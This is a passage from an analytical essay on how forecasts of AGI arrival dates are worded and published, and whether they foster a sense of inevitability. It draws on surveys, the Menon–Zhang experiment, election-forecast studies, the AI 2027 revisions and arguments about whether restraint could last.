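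These are sensible questions, but the answers can't show that a forecast is wrong, because a forecaster with a product to sell may still be right. Many forecasters, including most survey respondents and Metaculus users, have no product to sell. Véliz's example of a future people refused is smart glasses, which have failed in the market before. Customers could reject those by not buying them, but someone who never buys an AI product could still lose a job to one. Véliz wants companies to build a different kind of AI, which uses less energy and respects people's privacy, not to slow AI down. She thinks talk of inevitability hides that choice.

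Whatley and Agar (2025) offer a psychological explanation. They describe a "horizon bias", a tendency to think a technology is nearer than it is, especially when someone has laid out clear steps leading to it. They also cite a futurist's summary of research showing that people find an event more likely after imagining it in vivid detail. This could well apply to *AI 2027*. Each detail makes such a story more vivid but less likely to come true as a whole. If a story has eight steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all eight happen is

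$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17.$$

However, the research concerns how likely an event seems, not whether people think they could prevent it. A vivid story about a successful treaty should also make such a treaty seem more likely.

Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, a post from March 2026, that warnings from the people who most want to stop AGI gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. His example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control. Hegseth turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes.

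Marcus says that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". He is right to hedge, because an army might want a language model for surveillance even if it had never heard of AGI. Showing that the warnings made a difference would require evidence from inside the government, such as officials citing early dates when they decided to confront Anthropic. Marcus gives none, but his suspicion is reasonable, since the people issuing the warnings were influential in Washington.

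Like AI Now, the other critics analyse what powerful people said and did. They don't measure whether hearing a forecast changed anyone's beliefs. Their evidence shows that AGI talk often accompanies demands for money and freedom from regulation, but executives who want those things would probably find another argument if they couldn't use AGI.

### What the question takes for granted

Part of the complaint is about language. Asking "When will AGI arrive?" takes for granted that it will, which linguists call a presupposition. People who answer "in 2035" or "not for a very long time" both accept it. The only way to reject it is to give an answer like "perhaps never". The verb "arrive" also leaves out the fact that somebody has to build AGI. "When will a company build AGI?" has the same presupposition, but it mentions someone who could decide not to.

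Even critics of early dates talk as if AGI will arrive eventually. Marcus thinks forecasts of two or three years are absurd, yet he worries that people will have stopped listening "when true AGI does arrive".

Presupposing that AGI will arrive is weaker than claiming that it is inevitable, because AGI could arrive even if a government could have prevented it. Some listeners may still take the presupposition to mean that AGI is inevitable, and nobody seems to have tested how many do.

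The wording can affect the numbers too. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that Americans surveyed in 2023 gave a median of two years until AGI, but that median excludes everyone who answered that it would never happen. If 30 of 100 respondents said never, 35 said two years or less, and 35 gave a longer time, the median among those who gave a number would be about two years, although only 35 of the 100 expected AGI that soon.

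Other researchers first ask whether the event will happen, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panel. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) describes a 2024 survey of 1,026 people in Sweden, in which only 28.4% expected AI to lead to machines that could do all types of jobs as well as people.

### An experiment with three dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang have come closest to testing how a forecast date affects people. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The control group read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as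 retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of any of the policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies. UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says that earlier dates made people "slightly more anxious", which conflicts with both the abstract and the release's own statement that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than 2026.

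These results suggest that naming an early date does not have a large effect on the public. People who read "2026" were not noticeably more alarmed than people who read "2060". They were also no less willing to limit automation, which they might have been if the early date had made them feel helpless. The results are equally evidence against the hope of some campaigners that early dates will frighten people into demanding regulation.

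Menon and Zhang did not measure perceived inevitability, though, because they did not ask whether anyone could prevent the technology. Support for most of the policies wouldn't reveal it either. Someone who thinks automation is unstoppable has good reason to support retraining and a basic income, because both help people live with it. Of the policies named in the abstract, only limits on automation would hold it back.

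The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{610}+\frac{0.25}{610}} \approx 0.029,$$

or 2.9 percentage points. With the usual statistical standards, the researchers would have had a good chance (80%) of detecting a shift of eight points, but would probably have missed one of three. Detecting three points reliably would take about 4,400 people in each group. Three points would matter in a close vote, and reading one short text is a much weaker treatment than years of headlines.

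Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, report that workers' estimates of their own chance of losing a job to automation affect the policies they prefer. This suggests that a forecast could change people's politics by changing those estimates. But Menon and Zhang's respondents hardly revised their expectations when they read a date, which would explain why their politics stayed the same.

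The subject of a warning may matter more than its date. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about human extinction had the least, in every demographic group. This doesn't show that talk of extinction makes people fatalistic, because they may have disbelieved it or found it too remote.

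No published experiment seems to have shown people different forecast dates for AGI and then asked them whether it could still be prevented. The best available evidence on whether forecasts make people resigned to an outcome comes from elections.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes studied election forecasts in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). News sites had begun to report each candidate's chance of winning alongside, or instead of, their share in the polls. The two numbers can look very different. Suppose a forecast gives a candidate 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard error of two points. She loses only if the forecast is too high by more than one standard error, so her chance of winning is about 84%, which makes a race with a four-point gap look lopsided.

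In one experiment, people who saw a candidate's chance of winning became more certain about the result than people who saw the equivalent vote share, and many of them confused the two. In another, participants played a game in which voting for their side cost them money. They voted less when the forecast showed that one side was very likely to win, while changes in the forecast vote share made little difference. Westwood and colleagues also found, in survey data from 2016, that people who expected a decisive result were less likely to report having voted.

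This is probably the best experimental evidence that a published probability can discourage people from acting, but the game is a simplified version of an election. People also vote out of duty, habit and loyalty, which the game's payments don't reflect. The 2016 data show only a correlation and rely on people's own reports of whether they voted. In 2020, leading forecasts gave Joe Biden around a 90% or higher chance of winning, yet turnout was the highest in more than a century. Postal voting and strong feelings about Donald Trump probably explain much of that, but any discouraging effect was too small to prevent the high turnout.

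Applying the result to AGI takes some care. If voting costs $c$, winning is worth $B$, and $v$ is the chance that a single vote decides the result, a purely calculating person votes when

$$v \times B > c.$$

A forecast of 84% discourages voting because it suggests that the race isn't close, which lowers $v$. For AGI, $v$ corresponds to the chance that a person's effort changes whether or when someone builds it, and a forecast date gives little information about that chance. The earlier forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 90% chance without a strict limit and 10% with one. A person who hears only the 90% might give up, but hearing both numbers would give them an excellent reason to campaign for the limit. An early date may also raise $B$, since preventing a disaster in four years feels more urgent than preventing one in forty.

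The effect on AGI could therefore go either way. The election studies do suggest that people treat a high probability as closer to certain than it is, which supports the critics' worry about readers who see only "90% by 2030".

### What the public expects and wants

Polls show that most Americans expect someone to build very advanced AI. In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the AI race. The pollster's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that 75% thought "expert-level AI" would be developed, and 15% thought that technical limits or governments would prevent it. For "superhuman AI", the figures were 67% and 23%.

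The pollsters called this "perceived inevitability", but they had asked respondents what they expected to happen, not whether anyone could prevent it. They may also have encouraged the answer by telling respondents that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI.

The same people wanted to restrain the technology. Just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. In Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. If 75% expected expert-level AI and 73% wanted to slow development, the two groups must overlap by at least

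$$75 + 73 - 100 = 48$$

percentage points. So about half of the public, at a minimum, expected the technology and wanted to hold it back anyway.

Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about the abilities of current AI. People who scored higher were more likely to expect advanced AI, and they tended to support stronger regulation.

| Score on the knowledge test | Expect expert-level AI to be developed | Expect something to prevent it | Expect superhuman AI to be developed |
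|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86% | 8% | 77% |
| Moderate | 74% | 16% | 66% |
| Low | 59% | 26% | 54% |

If expecting advanced AI made people give up on controlling it, the most knowledgeable group should have been the least interested in regulation. The comparison is only a correlation, and the groups also differ in age, income and education, but it is evidence against a strong link between expecting advanced AI and giving up on controlling it.

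Later polls asked in different ways about slowing AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Interfax's Russian report *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* gives that survey's sample and dates. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers another poll, for Politico, and Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* gives results for six countries.

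| Poll | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 48% would pause development to reduce risks, 31% would continue, 22% don't know |
| Politico, six countries, September 2026 | Adults in the US, Canada, the UK, France, Spain and Germany | Support for a pause runs from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK |

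The 48% and the figure of nearly two-thirds from 2025 don't show that support for a pause fell, because the two polls asked different questions. Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, while Bryson Gillette asked how far they supported each of several approaches, so a respondent could back both a pause and regulation.

People can also want a pause without thinking one is possible. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told reporters that his main worry was losing his job to AI. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, and then, "It's going to evolve." This is the resignation that critics have in mind, but he didn't mention a date for AGI, and one man's remark doesn't show how common the feeling is.

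*What does the public think about AI?* (2025), a survey by the polling firm Public First, describes Americans of both parties as torn over whether slowing AI development was possible, and whether it would be worthwhile if it let China take the lead. Only about 21% of respondents expected anyone to build AGI before the end of the decade. Doubts about slowing AI were therefore far more common than belief in an early date, so many doubters must have had another reason. Competition with China is an obvious candidate.

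Belief in early AGI also predates the current wave of forecasts. Almost four years before ChatGPT, GovAI (2019) reported that the American public gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving within ten years. This was far more optimistic than the estimates AI researchers gave in surveys from that period. Most of the public respondents had probably never seen an expert forecast.

Since then, AI systems have improved and companies have invested enormous sums in them. Both developments give forecasters a reason to choose earlier dates and everyone else a reason to expect AGI, whether or not they read the forecasts. If more people expect AGI as forecast dates move earlier, the forecasts may have persuaded them, or they may be reacting to the same products and headlines as the forecasters. Only an experiment, or a comparison between places where people did and didn't hear the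 forecasts, could distinguish between these explanations.

People who feel powerless may still reject the technology. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) describes a growing backlash in the United States against the impression, created by AI's promoters, that AI is inevitable. Students booed when a graduation speaker called AI "the next Industrial Revolution".

### Forecasters who want to slow down

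Many people who forecast early AGI do so because they want to delay or prevent it. *AI 2027* was written as a warning, in the hope that readers would avoid its worse outcomes. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, argued that AI was progressing so fast that it needed to be slowed. Dario Amodei made the same argument in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Interfax, he called for independent auditors to examine companies' safety standards and for international cooperation on common rules for developing AI. The Blaze reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that it was time to pace development.

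These arguments would make no sense if no one could control the pace. But they allow for a weaker kind of inevitability, because someone can ask for five more years to prepare while assuming that AGI will follow. The people who made them also continued to run AI companies. Véliz would add that a frightening forecast can be a bid for power, since an executive may be asking for authority to manage the danger he is creating. That may be part of the motive, but auditors and shared rules would also limit the executives.

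Politicians' reactions don't fit a single explanation either. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause, citing the developers' own warnings, according to Digi24. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. President Trump opposed slowing down because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Marcus's account fits Trump's response quite well, but not the other two. A government can respond to the same warnings by speeding up or by considering a stop, depending on whom it fears more.

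The critics and the forecasters are both right, since warnings can help the companies and also lead to demands for restraint. By early October 2026 neither the calls nor the bill had produced a binding limit on development, so it is too early to say which effect is larger.

### Whether anyone could stop it

Some people defend the inevitability claim outright. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, published an essay in 2025 called *The future of AI is already written*. H. G. Wells had already called the future "just as settled and inevitable" as the past in a 1902 lecture, which Whatley and Agar quote. Mechanize's argument is more specific and relies on the history of invention and on competition.

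Inventors often produce the same thing independently once the necessary knowledge and materials exist. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. If Bell had taken up another career, the world would have had telephones at about the same time. Mechanize concludes that people discover technologies more than they choose them, and that the order of discovery depends mostly on each technology's prerequisites.

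Mechanize expects competition to bring about full automation whatever anyone prefers. It argues that a company that automates its work can undercut one that doesn't, and that a country that refuses a powerful technology falls behind its rivals. Refusing would therefore do the refuser great harm and change little, since others would go ahead. Mechanize also argues that automation is desirable. As a company selling automation, it has an interest in both conclusions.

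Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, but much weaker evidence that a ban on everyone would fail, because nobody was trying to stop Bell and Gray from developing the telephone. Lists of inventions also leave out whatever people decided not to build, so they make invention look more inevitable than it is.

People could have developed or spread several technologies but mostly didn't. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but no human cloning has been confirmed, and many countries forbid it. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and South Africa built some and then dismantled them. Kennedy's forecast was far too high, but it may have helped bring about the treaty that limited the spread of these weapons.

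Restraint has also failed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so. But China sent him to prison and few people have openly tried to follow him, which suggests that a rule can still prevent most violations after someone has broken it.

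A defender of Mechanize's view can reply that AGI would be far more useful than a cloned child. Countries lose almost nothing by giving up cloning, while a machine that does all human work would be worth trillions of dollars and could decide a war. This seems to be the best argument for inevitability. Nuclear weapons are a partial counterexample, since they offer a great military advantage and most countries that could build them have not. But many of those countries have an ally's protection, and several great powers did build nuclear weapons, whereas a single builder may be enough for AGI to arrive.

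Both sides also have to consider how long restraint would need to last. Suppose that governments agree not to build AGI, and that the agreement has a 2% chance of failing each year. The chance that it still holds after $T$ years is

$$0.98^T,$$

which is about 36% after 50 years and 13% after 100. With a constant risk of failure, someone almost certainly builds AGI in the end, so "eventually inevitable" is true of practically anything that is possible. It is also compatible with decades of delay, because the agreement is more likely than not to last 34 years.

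Now suppose the agreement becomes more secure with time, as inspectors gain experience and countries get used to it. If the annual risk of collapse is 2% in the first decade and halves each decade after that, the chance that the agreement holds forever is about two-thirds. In that case AGI will probably never exist, even though it is possible and people know roughly how to build it.

The dispute then depends on whether the risk of failure would rise or fall. Training a leading model now takes large data centres and specialised chips, which are hard to hide and come from few suppliers, so an agreement made soon might be fairly easy to check. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would make checking harder, because each year more people could train a dangerous model with equipment that attracts no attention. If that happened faster than inspection improved, the risk would rise and Mechanize would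 be right in the end. No one has good evidence about which would happen faster over several decades.

None of these arguments depends on a date. Ege Erdil of Mechanize expects AGI much later than Kokotajlo does, yet his company says nobody can prevent it, while Kokotajlo treats the outcome as something policy can change. Accepting Kokotajlo's date instead of Erdil's would mean there is less time to negotiate an agreement, but it would provide no new evidence about whether one could hold.

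## Stating and publishing a forecast

*AI 2027* is probably the best-documented case of what happens to an AGI forecast after publication, because its authors have published their revisions and responded to the press coverage in detail. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, thinks governments can still change the outcome, but someone who saw only the headlines about his work would have learned little except a predicted year.

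### *AI 2027* after publication

The authors started their first draft of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was still 2027, but it had moved later by the time they published. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander explained that they had kept the year because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely one and because changing it "would be annoying". The authors mentioned uncertainty in several places in the scenario, but they did not add a note to the foreword distinguishing the title year from their medians until November 2025.

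At the end of December 2025 the group released a new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and attributed a shift of roughly three to five years to better modelling. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc. magazine said in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034. In fact the scenario has two endings, and AI kills everyone in only one of them, in 2030.

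In its clarification of January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had also mixed up the forecasters. They had taken the dates on the project's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the default display used Lifland's settings. The size of the "delay" depends heavily on which numbers one compares:

| Comparison | Earlier date | Later date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
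| The scenario's title and Inc.'s date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, April 2025 and January 2026 | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI, April 2025 and January 2026 | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The project accepted some of the blame for the confusion because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

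Then, in April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August. At the same time, the group made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had previously implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns.

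The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect such AI to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AGI, by their top-expert standard, will arrive before 2028.

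Their main evidence was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November.

The evidence is less solid than the size of the revision suggests. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data, and OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply. He used little data from Anthropic because it has released less detail, so he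 may be describing slower companies.

The group called its November post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the group calls for an industry-wide pause in the same post, so it was predicting what would happen if nobody took its advice. The title leaves out that condition and again gives a single year.

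Two days later, the large Chinese news site 凤凰网 ran *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) under a headline that translates roughly as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune: super AI researcher may come next year". The condition appeared only in the body of the article.

### Steps for a forecaster who publishes

A forecaster should first say exactly what has to happen and who will decide whether it has. Otherwise, almost any impressive system can later count as fulfilling the forecast. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. To assess this prediction, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define what would count as fulfilling it.

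Even specialists use the same term for very different events. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people mean by AI "timelines", including the time until AI takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead. Lifland and colleagues describe their AGI milestone both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks. A system no better than ordinary staff could automate an office, so the first description might come true years before the second.

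The forecaster should then give a distribution, including the chance that the event doesn't happen this century. Without that chance, readers may think that a median year that assumes AGI will arrive, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050, means there is an even chance of AGI by that year.

The assumptions about policy and investment belong next to the date, where they are harder to miss. The forecaster also needs to specify how large a slowdown would violate them, because otherwise almost any pause could be used to excuse a missed date. If one company paused training for three months, for example, development would no longer be going as fast as is technically feasible, but the slowdown might not be "substantial".

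Publishing a second forecast that assumes a different policy helps keep readers from concluding that the date is fixed. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around questions like how the dates would change with different investment or diplomacy. The AI Futures Project published something close to this in July 2026, a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, global regulation under the plan would postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. But 2040 is a target, and a forecast would also need an estimate of how likely the regulation is to achieve it.

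Forecasters should disclose their financial and institutional interests so that readers don't mistake a sales pitch, or agreement among friends, for independent evidence. METR disclosed that one co-author of its report on Anthropic had received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. No METR employee owned Anthropic shares at the time, but METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Sözcü reports that Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and that OpenAI later let him keep them. Readers of his forecasts would reasonably want to know whether he still owns the shares.

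The RAND report is a good example of disclosure. Sarma and colleagues explain how they paid for the work, name the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic language models that drafted the text, and thank Kokotajlo, Cotra and Narayanan for their comments. Readers can see that some of the people whose arguments the report assesses had commented on it.

The last step is to keep a dated log of revisions, with the reasons written down at the time, so that nobody has to reconstruct old forecasts from headlines. The January clarification includes a log of revisions that goes back to 2018. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. He says he no longer remembers exactly why he changed it twice in 2024, but thinks one change came partly from spending time around people who expected AGI earlier. Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 is a guess based on the 30% chance he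 had given for 2040.

A log should also separate new evidence from corrections to the method. The December 2025 revision came largely from improving the model, while the November 2026 one came mainly from new measurements. The distinction matters when judging the forecasters, because only a correction to the method means that their earlier reasoning was faulty given what they already knew.

### Rewriting "AGI by 2033"

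Suppose a forecaster's work appeared under the headline "AGI by 2033". She might instead have published the following table, in which all numbers are illustrative.

| Event | Policy | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Chance of no arrival by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | Unrestricted development | 2029 | 2033 | 2045 | 8% |
| Desk work | Enforced slowdown | 2037 | 2048 | 2080 | 20% |
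| All work | Unrestricted development | 2035 | 2044 | 2070 | 15% |
| All work | Enforced slowdown | 2046 | 2065 | After 2100 | 30% |

"Desk work" means that an AI system matches experienced professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than they do. "All work" adds physical occupations. She names nine judges in advance, and each January they use blind comparisons with human workers to decide whether either event has happened.

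"Unrestricted development" means that no government limits training, and the computing power used to train the largest models at least triples each year until 2030. "Enforced slowdown" means that the countries with leading AI companies cap the size of training runs for ten years starting in 2028, and inspectors check that companies comply.

Below the table, she adds that she owns no shares in AI companies and that a foundation concerned about AI risk pays her salary. In her only log entry this month, she writes that she moved the first row's median from 2035 to 2033 because of new results on long tasks and did not change her method.

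The headline's 2033 is correct for only one row. To say what she expects to happen, she also needs the chance of a slowdown. Suppose she puts it at 30%, and thinks AI would have a 15% chance of matching people at desk work by 2033 despite the slowdown. Her overall probability for 2033 is then

$$0.7 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.15 \approx 0.40.$$

Drawing straight lines between the dates in the table puts her overall median at about 2038, five years later than the headline.

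This calculation assumes that governments are equally likely to act whether AI progress is fast or slow. They may be more likely to act if it is fast, and then a conditional forecast can be badly misleading. Say fast and slow progress are equally likely, that AGI takes 6 years if progress is fast and 20 if it is slow, and that a slowdown adds 5 years in either case. Governments impose it in 80% of the fast cases and 20% of the slow ones. The average waits are

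$$\text{with a slowdown: } 0.8 \times 11 + 0.2 \times 25 = 13.8 \text{ years},$$

$$\text{without one: } 0.2 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 20 = 17.2 \text{ years}.$$

AGI arrives 3.4 years earlier on average in the worlds where governments slow it down, even though the slowdown always delays it by five years. The forecaster should therefore state that her rows compare the same world under two policies. If they instead compare worlds where she expects a slowdown with worlds where she doesn't, a legislator can't use them to judge what a slowdown would do.

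A newspaper won't print all of this, but it could print "AI has even odds of matching office professionals by 2033 if nobody slows it down, forecaster says".

### Declining to name a year

Yudkowsky thinks forecasters shouldn't name years at all. In his 2021 essay on comparisons between computers and brains, he called doing so "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He had avoided turning his intuitions about when AGI would arrive into probabilities because he feared that the numbers would be worse than the intuitions and that he would then rely on the numbers. He also said that thinking about these dates had not been good for his mental health, and he worried that others might cope less well.

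A reader of the essay compared the situation to having to play Russian roulette once a year, with a number of bullets that depends on the state of technology. The player should spend the year trying to escape the game, not calculating the likely date of death. The reader admitted, though, that the escape plan might depend on the date. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving four rounds is

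$$\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^4 \approx 0.48,$$

and the chance of surviving ten is about 0.16. An escape plan that takes ten years is therefore a poor one, and the player needs at least a rough idea of the odds to know that.

People who don't publish a date still act on one. Yudkowsky conceded in the same essay that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. Nobody can score an unstated date, and he could change it without anyone noticing, perhaps including himself. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group makes a similar point when it defends publishing a model instead of weighing the arguments "implicitly and all in our head".

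Yudkowsky's worry about bad numbers is still reasonable. A person may have a sound sense that AGI is close without being able to say whether the chance by 2035 is 40% or 70%, and once they pick 55%, they may start making plans that depend on it. But saying "soon" doesn't solve the problem, because it could mean three years or thirty. They could instead give a forecast that is only as precise as their judgment, such as "at least a one-in-ten chance within ten years", which is enough for some of the decisions discussed earlier.

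Someone who worries mainly that publishing a forecast would influence the public could deposit a sealed, dated forecast with a third party and open it later for others to score. The third party would also need to record how many forecasts the person had sealed, because otherwise the person could seal ten and reveal only the best. But nobody else could find mistakes in the reasoning while there was still time to act on the forecast.

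### What better wording can't fix

Some readers will remember only the median, or only the year in the title, however carefully the forecaster words the rest. Specialists sometimes overlook the qualifications too. Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, thinks the November revision went in the right direction, but he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than just a possibility. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50%.

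A clear format also does not improve the probabilities, and it may make bad ones more persuasive. The table for "AGI by 2033" looks far more authoritative than the headline, even though all sixteen of its entries are invented.

Readers can't inspect evidence that a company has withheld, however a forecast is worded, but the forecaster can show how much the date depends on that evidence. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and 凤凰网 reports that different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If Lifland and colleagues published a median for each end of that range, readers who doubt the redacted data could see which date to use instead.
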